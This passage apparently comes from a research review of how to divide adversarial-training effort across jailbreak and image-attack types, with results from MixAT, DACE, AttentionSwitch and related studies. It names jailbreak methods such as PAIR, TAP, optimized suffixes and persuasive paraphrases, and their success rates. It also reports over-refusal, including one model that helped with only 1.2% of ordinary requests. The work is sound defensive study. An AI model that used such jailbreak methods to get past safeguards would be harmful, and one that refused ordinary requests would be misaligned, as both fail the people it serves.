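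On Qwen2.5-7B, DACE lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak from 70.1% to 6.8%, while MAGIC lowered it to 19.8%. However, the judge that produced these figures also supplied the training reward. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ASR was 25.7% for DACE and 26.2% for MAGIC. With a third judge, DACE's ASR was 21 points lower than MAGIC's. Better evidence comes from tests with direct requests and five attack algorithms that DACE hadn't trained on, all judged by GPT-4o. In these tests, DACE's average ASR was 4.3 to 11.3 points lower than MAGIC's, depending on the base model. X-Teaming still succeeded on 79.1% of requests, down from 94.9%.

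Unlike ReSI, DACE has ablations relevant to the choice of attacks. Without the coverage bonus, successful attacks filled only 34.7% of the grid, and the WildJailbreak ASR was 15.0%, compared with 6.8% for the full system. Without replay, the attacks covered 99.1% of the grid, but those archived around step 100 succeeded 24.5% of the time against the final defender, compared with 7.3% for the full system. Giving MAGIC the grid without the bonus barely helped, which suggests that the benefit comes from rewarding variety and not from the categories.

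Yu and colleagues ran each ablation only once, on one base model. Three runs of the full system ranged from 6.2% to 7.6%, so the difference from 15.0% is probably more than variation between runs. The judge, however, is again the one used in training. The comparison shows that encouraging an even spread is better than leaving the attacker to choose, but it doesn't test an even spread against directing more attacks at the weakest cells.

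### How far these systems are from the theory

The bounds for multi-distribution learning don't apply directly to either system:

| | Theory | ReSI | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of a class | Come from a fixed distribution | Target each newly accepted model | Change as the attacker learns |
| What gets more examples | Classes with high loss | Sources whose pilots reduce ASR most | Successful attacks and emptier cells |
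| Result | A mixture or vote of several models | One model | One model |

ReSI's rule is closer to the average-optimal allocation described earlier than to a worst-class rule. It measures how much a source's examples improve the model on a common test, so it could neglect a source that remains dangerous but is hard to learn from. DACE's bonus mainly encourages exploration, since it sends the attacker to neglected cells whether or not the defender is weak there.

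Forgetting is also a bigger problem for both systems than for the theoretical algorithms. A mixture retains resistance to earlier attacks because it keeps the models from earlier rounds, whereas a single model can lose that resistance with its next update. Replaying earlier examples is a partial substitute for keeping those models, and DACE does it throughout. ReSI's accepted recipes included replayed examples in only two of the eight rounds, where they made up 44% of the training set for Ministral and 20% for DeepSeek.

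## Image classifiers trained against several kinds of attack

Researchers made the first direct comparisons of average and worst-case training over several attack types on image classifiers, because attacks on images are well defined and take little computation to generate. The attacker changes a picture slightly so that the model gives it the wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an attack succeeds if the model misclassifies the picture, so no judge is needed. A numerical limit on the change makes attacks comparable, and a search algorithm can use gradients to find strong attacks automatically. The search often takes only about ten steps per picture, so researchers can attack every training image in several ways.

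These studies report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly both with and without an attack. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

### Every attack or only the strongest

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two strategies. Both run all $K$ attacks on each of the $m$ training images. The "avg" strategy trains on every attacked version, while the "max" strategy trains only on the version of each image with the highest loss:

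$$\text{avg: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \ell_k(x_i) \qquad\qquad \text{max: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max_k \ell_k(x_i)$$

"Max" takes the maximum separately for each image, so it is the objective described earlier for attackers who try every attack, not the worst-class objective. The corresponding measure is union accuracy, the share of images that no attack breaks.

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used three kinds of attack. Spread noise ($\ell_\infty$) changes every pixel a little. Concentrated noise ($\ell_1$) has a limit on the total change, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. The third attack rotates the picture by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to three pixels. They trained one set of models on both kinds of noise and another on spread noise and rotations:

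| Training | Both noises: union | Both noises: average | Noise and rotation: union | Noise and rotation: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread noise only | 16.4% | 44.9% | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 41.3% |
| Avg | 59.4% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 73.0% |
| Max | 61.1% | 64.1% | 65.7% | 72.4% |
| No trade-off | 66.2% | 68.6% | 71.0% | about 77% |

The last row shows what one model could reach if it matched each single-attack model on that model's own attack. Both strategies fall five to seven points short of it in union accuracy, but they beat training on one attack by a wide margin. The gap between the two strategies is much smaller. "Max" leads in union accuracy by 1.7 and 0.5 points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 test images.

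Union accuracy is only a few points below average accuracy for the two kinds of noise, so the classifier withstands both attacks or neither on most images, much as different jailbreaks tend to succeed on the same requests. This overlap leaves "max" less room to improve on "avg".

Memorization may be another reason. Both strategies reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and Tramèr and Boneh conclude that training on several attacks widened the generalization gap. They suspect that the models memorize more because they fail to learn features that resist both attacks. For any model that fits its training data perfectly, the two objectives differ little. The attacks were generated anew at every step, but from the same images. A language-model team that generates new jailbreaks from the same few hundred harmful requests could run into the same problem.

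Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that some is unavoidable in an artificial task where a classifier can rely on one strong clue or many weak ones. Noise concentrated on the strong clue can reverse it, and noise spread across the weak clues can reverse them all. Every classifier's average error over these two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than guessing. Real photographs contain more varied clues, so the proof doesn't establish how large such conflicts are in practice.

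### When the attack search fails

On MNIST, "max" reached a union accuracy of 83.8% against spread noise and rotations, compared with 82.9% for "avg" and 91.4% if there were no trade-off. Separate models could each resist one of three kinds of noise, but a model trained on all three had only 52% accuracy against attacks that don't use gradients.

The cause was partly gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become less useful for finding attacks. The classifier learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Small changes to a dark pixel then had no effect on the loss, so the gradient was zero and the search missed larger changes that would have fooled the model. As a result, the training loss was low for attacks that still worked.

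This is particularly bad for worst-case training. "Max" picks the attack with the highest measured loss, so it skips an attack whose search has stalled, even when the model most needs training against that attack.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate searches with a single one. At each step, their algorithm tries one move of each type, keeps whichever raises the loss most, and continues from there. A search for concentrated noise can thus start from a picture that a step of spread noise has already changed. They trained on three kinds of noise, adding one that limits the Euclidean size of the change ($\ell_2$):

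| Training | CIFAR-10: worst attack type | CIFAR-10: union | MNIST: worst attack type | MNIST: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 42.5% | 40.6% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Max | 39.4% | 34.9% | 51.0% | 42.1% |
| Single search | 48.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% | 58.4% |

The single search improved union accuracy over the better of the two older strategies by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.3 points on MNIST. It also had the highest mean accuracy over the three attack types on both datasets. The attacks differ in strength from those of Tramèr and Boneh, so the two tables aren't comparable.

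"Max" beat "avg" on MNIST but lost to it on CIFAR-10, even though "max" is supposed to improve union accuracy. Maini and colleagues note that "max" would train on the true worst attack if each separate search were perfect. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore evidence of poor optimization rather than of the average being the better objective. The older strategies were also hard to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings tried for "max" gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the settings tried for the single search gave more than 50%.

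### Attacks that combine two types

Union accuracy covers only attackers who use one attack type at a time. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who mixes two types within the same total allowance, using a fraction $\beta$ of the allowed rotation and shift and $1-\beta$ of the allowed noise. With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the attacker can turn the picture by up to 15 degrees and change each pixel by up to half the usual limit.

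| Model trained with "max" | Either attack | A mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, both noises | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, noise and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |

A linear classifier shows why mixing the two kinds of noise gained so little. Its score changes in proportion to the noise, so the damage from a mixture is a weighted average of the damage each attack would do alone, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Rotation moves pixels instead of adding to them, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing it with noise can be strictly stronger than either attack alone, even against a linear classifier. On MNIST, the mixed attack raised the error rate from 16.2% to 37.4%. A classifier with a low worst-class ASR over a list of attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to combinations of them.

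### When the classes are labels

Other researchers have compared how vulnerable images with different labels, such as "cat" or "ship", are to a single type of attack. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, found that ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 left the best label with 74% robust accuracy and the worst with 23%, although every label had the same number of training images. An attacker who can choose which images to alter would choose those with the worst-performing label.

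Their method, class focused online learning, draws each training image in two stages. It picks a label, then a random image with that label. The probability of picking label $y$ is

$$p_y = \frac{\gamma}{k} + (1-\gamma)\,q_y$$

where $k$ is the number of labels and $q$ is a set of exponential weights that favours labels with high losses. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and ten labels, each label gets at least 5% of the training. This resembles the partial-switching objective, with half of the training spread evenly and half aimed at the weak labels. The method raised the worst label from 23.5% to 32.0%, while average robust accuracy fell from 51.4% to 50.1%. Over three runs, raising $\gamma$ to 0.9 brought the average back to 51.1% but left the worst label at 27.2%.

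Pethick and colleagues also tried giving more weight to individual hard images, whatever their label. That left accuracy on the worst label almost unchanged, at 23.7%. Conditional value at risk over labels did little better, at 24.4%. Knowing the groups apparently helped a lot here, as long as the method used them well.

*WAT* (worst-class adversarial training; Li and Liu, 2023) used the no-regret weight update described earlier but calculated the weights from losses on held-out images. The step size controls the trade-off between worst-label and average accuracy. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 improved worst-label accuracy by 7.5 points and lowered the average by 1.6. Raising it again to 0.5 improved worst-label accuracy by only 1.0 point and lowered the average by 2.1. In another test, Li and Liu set the weight of the weakest label by hand. Tripling it from 0.05 to 0.15 improved accuracy on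 that label considerably, but at 0.25 both average and worst-label accuracy fell, presumably because another label had become the worst.

In *DAFA* (distance-aware fair adversarial training), Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) take the extra weight for a hard label from the labels it resembles, instead of from all the others. They noticed that models mostly mistake attacked cats for dogs and other animals, not for trucks. Cats were the hardest label in a set of five animals and the easiest in a set with four kinds of vehicle and other objects. Suppose the model on average gives attacked dogs a 50% probability of being dogs, and gives attacked cats a 20% probability of being dogs and less than 50% of being cats. With the default setting, DAFA then moves $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ of weight from dogs to cats. If the model gives attacked cats only a 1% probability of being trucks, trucks lose almost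 no weight to cats. DAFA also lets the training attacks make larger changes to pictures with hard labels.

We can compare the three methods using the break-even share from earlier, the fraction of attackers who must target the weakest label before the new model is better overall. The baseline for WAT and DAFA is TRADES, a common form of adversarial training that balances robustness against accuracy on untouched images.

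| Source of the figures | Method | Average | Worst label | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pethick and colleagues | Ordinary adversarial training | 51.4% | 23.5% | |
| | Class focused online learning | 50.1% | 32.0% | 13% |
| Li and Liu | TRADES | 48.6% | 21.7% | |
| | WAT | 46.0% | 30.1% | 24% |
| Lee and colleagues | TRADES | 49.8% | 21.3% | |
| | WAT | 46.3% | 28.6% | 33% |
| | DAFA | 49.1% | 30.5% | 8% |

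DAFA did better than WAT in the one direct comparison, lowering average accuracy by 0.8 points rather than 3.5. Most of DAFA's gain came from the weights. Changing only the weights brought accuracy on the worst label to 28.1%, while changing only the attack limits brought it to 23.6%.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments confirm that training on several attacks helps, but don't settle whether the average or the maximum is better. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied defenders who learn of new attack types one at a time. Fine-tuning a model on a new attack alone made it weaker against the earlier ones. Penalizing how far attacks can move the model's outputs improved union accuracy over three attack types by 5.48%.

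Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, used 21 attack types, including simulated fog, blur and snow. Running all of them at every step took 20 times as long as picking one at random, but the weighted average of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was practically the same (51.5% and 51.4%). Picking attacks more often when the model did badly on them gave 51.5%. The paper's new sampler, which favours attacks whose losses are falling and whose use seems to lower the losses on other attacks, gave 51.8%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On a set of house-number photographs, the new sampler gave 57.8%, compared with 55.9% for random picking. All these figures are averages, so a comparison of worst-case accuracy could give different results.

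The same study measured transfer by fine-tuning a model on one attack at a time. Training on pixel noise improved robustness to most of the weather-like distortions, but training on most of those distortions reduced robustness to noise. Transfer also depended on direction for suffix attacks on language models. The net change in robustness across all pairs of attacks was slightly negative.

The gap between labels has also persisted. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, found 71.9% robust accuracy for ships and 21.2% for cats with ordinary adversarial training. They propose training for the worst mix of labels within a ball, measuring distance by the $\chi^2$-divergence instead of the KL divergence. For a small enough radius $\eta$, the worst-case loss then has a simple form:

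$$\text{mean}(L_k) + \sqrt{\eta\,\text{Var}(L_k)}$$

Training therefore reduces both the average loss and the spread between labels. For losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0 and a radius of 0.1, the objective is 1.15 and the weights are 0.24, 0.28 and 0.48.

Zhi and colleagues also retested the older methods with AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks. Accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 label was 24.5% with TRADES, 30.9% with WAT and 32.3% with the new method. Class focused online learning raised worst-label accuracy by only 3.3 points, from 18.8% to 22.1%, compared with 10.3 points against a weaker attack, and average accuracy fell by four points. Pethick and colleagues had reported a larger gain under AutoAttack, from 12.6% to 20.7%, so the size of the benefit seems to depend on the training setup as well as the test.

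With 100 labels, none of these methods helps the worst label much. On CIFAR-100, that label had 1% or 2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with every method that Zhi and colleagues tried, a difference of one image, since the test set has 100 images per label. More generally, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from multi-attack training and new objectives as still limited, and larger models as helpful but compute-intensive.

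### What carries over to text

Of the findings on image classifiers, the failures of attack search probably carry over best to language models. A jailbreak generator can get stuck, just as a gradient search can, making its attack class look safe. This is more likely with text, because the search has to choose among separate words instead of adjusting pixel values smoothly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) observes that automated attacks on undefended language models typically succeeded well under 100% of the time, whereas image attacks could break undefended classifiers completely. That is partly out of date, since X-Teaming succeeded on nearly every request against two of the models in the ReSI experiments before their extra training. But a generator that breaks an undefended model may still miss the weaknesses of a defended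 one. A team should check a class that looks safe with a different kind of generator before cutting its share of the budget.

Sampling one attack per step should also save compute for text, where the saving matters more because some jailbreaks take thousands of times as much compute as others. Combined attacks are also likely to be a bigger problem for text, because an attacker can put a persuasive paraphrase inside a role-play without giving anything up, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's attacker had to reduce the noise to add some rotation.

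The fixed limits on image attacks have no counterpart for chatbots. Rando and colleagues explain that a small limit on pixel changes makes sense because the picture should still show the same thing, whereas a chatbot should not give a harmful answer to any prompt. "Paraphrases" is therefore an open-ended class, unlike "noise of up to 4/255 per pixel", and a worst-class result covers only the paraphrases that the team's generator can produce.

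The label experiments are the least direct guide to dividing a budget across attack classes. A classifier must choose between cat and dog, so extra weight on cats lowers accuracy on dogs. Paraphrase and role-play attacks don't compete in this way, because the model should refuse both. A disguised harmful request most resembles a harmless request in the same style. If DAFA's findings carry over to text, extra weight on role-play attacks would mainly make the model refuse harmless role-play, so a team would need to measure those refusals as well as results on the other attack classes.

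## Language models trained on mixtures of attacks

Few experiments on language models hold the amount of training fixed, change the mix of attacks and report each attack's success rate separately. *MIXAT* reports the most detailed of these. It introduces mixed adversarial training (MixAT), which combines persuasive paraphrases with continuous attacks, two of the kinds of attack that take the least compute to generate.

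### Two ways to combine two attacks

MixAT starts with a set of harmful requests and paraphrases of them, which another language model writes using 40 persuasion strategies. For each batch, the training code picks paraphrases with probability $\alpha$ and plain requests with probability $1-\alpha$. It then runs a ten-step continuous attack on the chosen text. When the batch starts from paraphrases, the set of possible attacks on a request $x$ is

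$$N(x) = \{x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ contains the paraphrases and $\delta$ is the shift in the embeddings, which can be no larger than $\epsilon$. By default, $\alpha$ is 0.5. A run has 300 batches of 64 examples and trains low-rank adapters.

The alternative is DualAT, the variant with separate losses. It trains on unmodified paraphrases in a share $\alpha$ of the batches and on continuous attacks on plain requests in the rest.

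DualAT divides a fixed number of batches between two attack classes. MixAT includes a continuous attack in every batch, and $\alpha$ only sets how often that attack starts from a paraphrase, so a single MixAT example can train the model against both classes.

### What each kind of training leaves open

The table shows attack success rates for Zephyr-7B. Two of the attacks, TAP and PAIR, use a second language model to refine the prompt. "Continuous, released" is the model that Xhonneux and colleagues published, and "continuous, retrained" is a new model trained with their code.

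| | Paraphrases only | Continuous, released | Continuous, retrained | DualAT | MixAT | MixAT with 10% suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 17.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Persuasive paraphrases | 2.5% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Refined prompts (TAP) | 5.0% | 42.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Refined prompts (PAIR) | 15.0% | 42.5% | 55.0% | 15.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
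| Evolved templates | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimized suffixes | 55.0% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57.5% | 5.0% | 0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| **Mean ASR** | 22.1% | 20.0% | 17.1% | 6.1% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| **Worst-class ASR** | 57.5% | 42.5% | 55.0% | 15.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| **At-least-one ASR** | 77.5% | 70.0% | 67.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
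| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 94.0% | 50.8% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 74.0% | 56.4% |

Each kind of training leaves a different weakness. Paraphrases alone nearly eliminate successful paraphrase attacks but leave the model open to suffixes and human-written jailbreaks. Continuous attacks alone give much better protection against those two, but persuasion and refined prompts still often work. Either way, at least one attack succeeds on more than two thirds of requests. DualAT reduces this to 22.5% and MixAT to 15%. (The text of *MIXAT* gives 12.5% for MixAT, which matches a separate test without direct requests or human-written jailbreaks.)

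The same weaknesses appear on other models. On Llama3-8B, training on paraphrases reduced their success rate from 45% to 2.5%, but the rate for suffixes rose from 47.5% to 52.5%. Continuous training reduced the rate for suffixes to 7.5%, but PAIR's rate rose from 67.5% to 70%. On Qwen2.5-32B, paraphrase training apparently made the model weaker against evolved templates, whose success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%.

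| At-least-one ASR | Paraphrases only | Continuous, retrained | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 77.5% | 67.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 70.0% | 82.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 67.5% | 82.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 95.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.0% | 92.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% |

MixAT has the lowest attack success rate on all six models, so the advantage of combining the attacks is unlikely to be chance, but the size of that advantage varies. After MixAT, adversarial suffixes still succeeded on 40% of requests on Mistral-7B, compared with 5% on Llama3.1-8B. A team that copied a mixture from one model to another could miss a large weakness.

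### Two versions of the same defense

Which of the two continuous models looks better depends on the objective. The retrained model has a lower mean ASR than the released one (17.1% against 20.0%) but a higher worst-class ASR (55.0% against 42.5%). If attackers start out using all seven attacks equally, the released model is better once about 19% of them switch to the weakest class.

However, that comparison rests on 40 requests and a single run of each attack. *MIXAT* reports two more runs of five of the attacks against the released model:

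| | PAIR | Mean of five attacks | Highest of five | At-least-one ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, run 1 | 42.5% | 26.5% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Released, run 2 | 17.5% | 15.5% | 27.5% | 40.0% |
| Released, run 3 | 5.0% | 18.5% | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| Retrained, one run | 55.0% | 24.0% | 55.0% | 67.5% |

The rate for PAIR ranged from 5% to 42.5% across the three runs, which used the same model and requests. On these five attacks, the released model has a lower mean than the retrained model in two of its three runs, so the retrained model's advantage in the mean may not be real. The released model has the lower worst-class ASR in all three, but the retrained model had only one run.

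PAIR's result changed again in a larger test on 240 requests. Its success rate against the released model was 20.8%, about half the figure in the main table, while paraphrases and TAP tied for the highest rate at 38.3%. A team that had allocated its budget based on the first run could have spent as much on PAIR as on TAP.

The larger test also showed weaknesses that had not appeared in the smaller one. In the 40-request test, direct requests, paraphrases, refined prompts and evolved templates never succeeded against MixAT. In the 240-request test, at least one of these attacks succeeded on 6.7% of requests, and PAIR had the highest individual success rate, at 4.5%. The larger test left out optimized suffixes, the class MixAT was weakest against, because generating them for one model would have taken six days on a single A100 processor.

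### Changing the ratio

The most direct evidence on allocation comes from training Zephyr-7B with different values of $\alpha$. The two methods are identical when no batches use paraphrases.

| Share of batches with paraphrases | DualAT: paraphrases | DualAT: suffixes | DualAT: at least one | MixAT: paraphrases | MixAT: direct requests | MixAT: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.5% | 12.5% | 75.0% | 47.5% | 0% | 75.0% |
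| 10% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 47.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 72.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 65.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| 40% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 5.0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 0% | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| 80% | 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
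| 90% | 2.5% | 30.0% | 32.5% | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

DualAT leaves the model vulnerable to paraphrases and refined prompts when it trains on too few paraphrases, and to suffixes when it trains on too many. The at-least-one attack success rate (ASR) is 15% to 27.5% when paraphrases make up between 50% and 80% of the mixture, and above 70% at either extreme. Rolf and colleagues found a similar pattern in their datasets.

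The objective would hardly have affected the choice of share, because 70% gives DualAT its lowest mean ASR (4.3%) and its lowest at-least-one ASR, and ties for its lowest worst-class ASR.

MixAT avoids this trade-off. Even when every batch starts from paraphrases, the model still trains on continuous attacks, so suffix attacks succeed only 2.5% of the time, compared with 55% for DualAT. Combining two attacks in one example can therefore reduce the need to choose between them, but it won't work for every pair and it increases the compute per example. With the same processors and number of steps, a Zephyr-7B run took four hours with MixAT and just under three with paraphrases alone.

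The first few paraphrases helped MixAT most. Using them in a tenth of the batches, or about 30 out of 300, reduced the at-least-one ASR from 75% to 22.5% and the ASR for PAIR, which wasn't in the training set, from 25% to 2.5%. The at-least-one ASR shows no clear trend at shares of 30% or more. Across those eight settings, it averages 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If all eight models had the same true rate, testing each on 40 independent requests would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points by chance. The low rate at 60% and the higher one at 70% are therefore weak evidence about the best share.

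*MIXAT* also warns that too many paraphrases can weaken a model against direct requests, because training then includes too few plain ones. The evidence is thin with MixAT, where direct requests succeeded three times in 40 at shares of 80% and 100% but never at 90%. It is stronger for training on paraphrases without continuous attacks, after which direct requests succeeded 17.5% of the time on Zephyr-7B and 22.5% on Llama3-8B. The rate on Llama3-8B before training was 25%.

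Over-refusal also varies too much between runs to rank the mixtures. Three MixAT runs with the same settings and different random seeds answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless XSTest requests. A team could make comparisons fairer by adjusting each model to answer the same share of harmless requests. *MIXAT* describes an adjustment that takes little compute, which is to multiply the trained adapter weights by a constant. Smaller constants reduce over-refusal but let more attacks succeed.

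### Fixed and fresh attacks

Refreshing the attacks during training had a larger effect than most changes in the ratio. With attacks fixed before training, MixAT's at-least-one ASR on Zephyr-7B was 25% instead of 15%, and PAIR succeeded on 20% of requests instead of none. The difference was bigger on Llama3-8B:

| Llama3-8B | Fresh attacks | Fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0% | 12.5% |
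| Persuasive paraphrases | 0% | 12.5% |
| Refined prompts (PAIR) | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Optimized suffixes | 22.5% | 40.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 0% | 25.0% |
| At-least-one ASR | 25.0% | 55.0% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 40.0% | 56.0% |

The fixed version answered more harmless requests, so part of its higher ASR may come from refusing less often overall. But on Zephyr-7B, the two versions answered almost the same share of harmless requests (73.6% and 74.0%), and the fixed version was still weaker.

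Old attacks can also distort the measurements that a team uses to allocate its budget. PAIR prompts written for the original Zephyr-7B succeeded 15% of the time against the retrained continuous model, while prompts written for the retrained model succeeded 55% of the time. For suffixes, the rates were 2.5% and 12.5%. A team that tests each new model on a saved set of attacks could conclude that a class no longer needs training when it still does.

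### A tenth of the examples and most of the compute

Because MixAT was weak against optimized suffixes, the researchers trained another version in which 10% of examples started from suffixes, 45% from paraphrases and 45% from plain requests. They shortened the suffix search to 100 steps, compared with 500 in testing. Training Zephyr-7B on one H200 processor still took 16 hours instead of about two, and the estimated cost rose from $10.60 to $80.20.

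These times imply that an ordinary batch took about 25 seconds and a batch of suffixes about 28 minutes, or 68 times as long. Suffixes therefore used about 88% of the training time, although they were only a tenth of the examples. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 68 on Llama3-8B and 72 on Qwen2.5-14B. Other attacks can also take a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues report an average of about 444,000 tokens for one adaptive attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

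The extra 14 hours reduced the worst-class ASR on Zephyr-7B from 12.5% to 5%, but reduced the mean ASR only from 2.5% to 2.1%, so a team that minimizes the average would have little reason to use the extra time. Across the three models, suffixes succeeded on 16 of 120 requests without suffix training and on 3 of 120 with it, so the improvement against suffixes is probably real.

The rule for compute budgets described earlier gives a rough check on the 10% share. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a class whose examples each take 68 times as much compute should get about one seventeenth as many examples as another class of equal frequency and difficulty. The suffixes got more than a fifth as many examples as the paraphrases. Under the average objective, that would be right only if the frequency of suffix attacks multiplied by their difficulty were about seven times as high as for paraphrases. This seems unlikely,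 because Piet and colleagues thought suffixes were less common in practice. The rule for equal losses ignores compute, so a worst-class objective can justify the extra time.

Training on attacks that take little compute to generate can also protect a model against attacks that take more. On Zephyr-7B, training on continuous attacks alone reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 85% to 12.5% or less. A team could therefore use continuous attacks for most of the training and generate suffixes only if the model remains vulnerable to them.

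*MIXAT* compares mixtures at a fixed number of training steps rather than fixed compute, so it doesn't show that suffixes are the best use of 16 hours. That is enough time for almost eight ordinary MixAT runs, or for generating and testing many new paraphrases. A fair comparison would give each mixture the same number of hours.

### How many examples are enough

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the total number of examples instead of the mix. Their defense leaves the language model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of 20% of the attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. They trained it with either 30 or 120 examples, half of them harmful. The harmful half included direct requests, human-written jailbreaks and optimized suffixes, with either five or 20 of each.

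The tests covered five chat models, with 235 prompts for each of nine attacks, six of which were not in the training set. On average, the original models failed to reject 28.8% of attacks. This fell to 3.4% after training on 30 examples and 1.0% after training on 120. But over-refusal on XSTest rose from 10.1% with 30 examples to 13.0% with 120.

Most of the improvement from the larger set came on two of the models. The table shows the share of attacks that they failed to reject:

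| Training attack | DeepSeek, 5 examples | DeepSeek, 20 examples | OpenChat, 5 examples | OpenChat, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Optimized suffixes | 6.8% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 27.2% | 1.3% | 26.0% | 5.5% |

Five direct requests were enough, so the other 15 could hardly have helped against that class. The defense against human-written jailbreaks was still weak with five examples but improved greatly with 20. A team that had tested after the first 30 examples would have had good reason to use most of the remaining 90 for human-written jailbreaks and harmless requests. Obidov and colleagues didn't test an uneven split, so how much this would have saved is unknown.

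The rate for human-written jailbreaks also fell much more than the halving that an exponent of 0.5 would predict: by a factor of 21 on DeepSeek and almost five on OpenChat. Some of the improvement may have come from the other classes, which also grew. Still, the default exponent may underestimate how much a class can gain from its first few examples.

Obidov and colleagues ran ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, but those results are little help in estimating how much data a team needs. Fine-tuning often damaged the model so badly that its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell to about 25%, the level of random guessing with four options. One such model rejected 99.95% of attacks but responded helpfully to only 1.2% of ordinary requests.

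A second study of data quantity used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks, or experts. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, looked for experts that successful jailbreaks activate more often than refused requests do. They fine-tuned those experts, then trained the router to route jailbreaks more like plain harmful requests. In most settings, training on 25% to 50% of the available attack samples gave about the same robustness as training on all of them, though results for persuasion fluctuated more.

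The savings may not carry over to a model with little safety training. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a base model on general instructions without refusals, along with varying amounts of safety data. Two thousand safety examples helped a lot, but the model needed up to 60,000 to respond well to about 95% of harmful and harmless test prompts. The chat models in the *AttentionSwitch* experiments could already refuse, so their training mostly had to extend refusal to harmful requests disguised in new ways.

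### Transfer that is really over-refusal

Liang and colleagues also compared training on a single attack with training on a mixture of three: obfuscated text, stories nested inside other stories, and persuasion. The table shows the share of attacks two models resisted, followed by the share of harmless XSTest requests they refused.

| Model and training attack | Obfuscation | Nested stories | Persuasion | Harmless requests refused |
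|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 47% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| Obfuscation | 100% | 18% | 20% | 12% |
| Nested stories | 38% | 100% | 16% | 12% |
| Persuasion | 39% | 58% | 100% | 24% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 98% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 4% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Obfuscation | 100% | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| Nested stories | 2% | 100% | 19% | 9% |
| Persuasion | 0% | 6% | 100% | 16% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |

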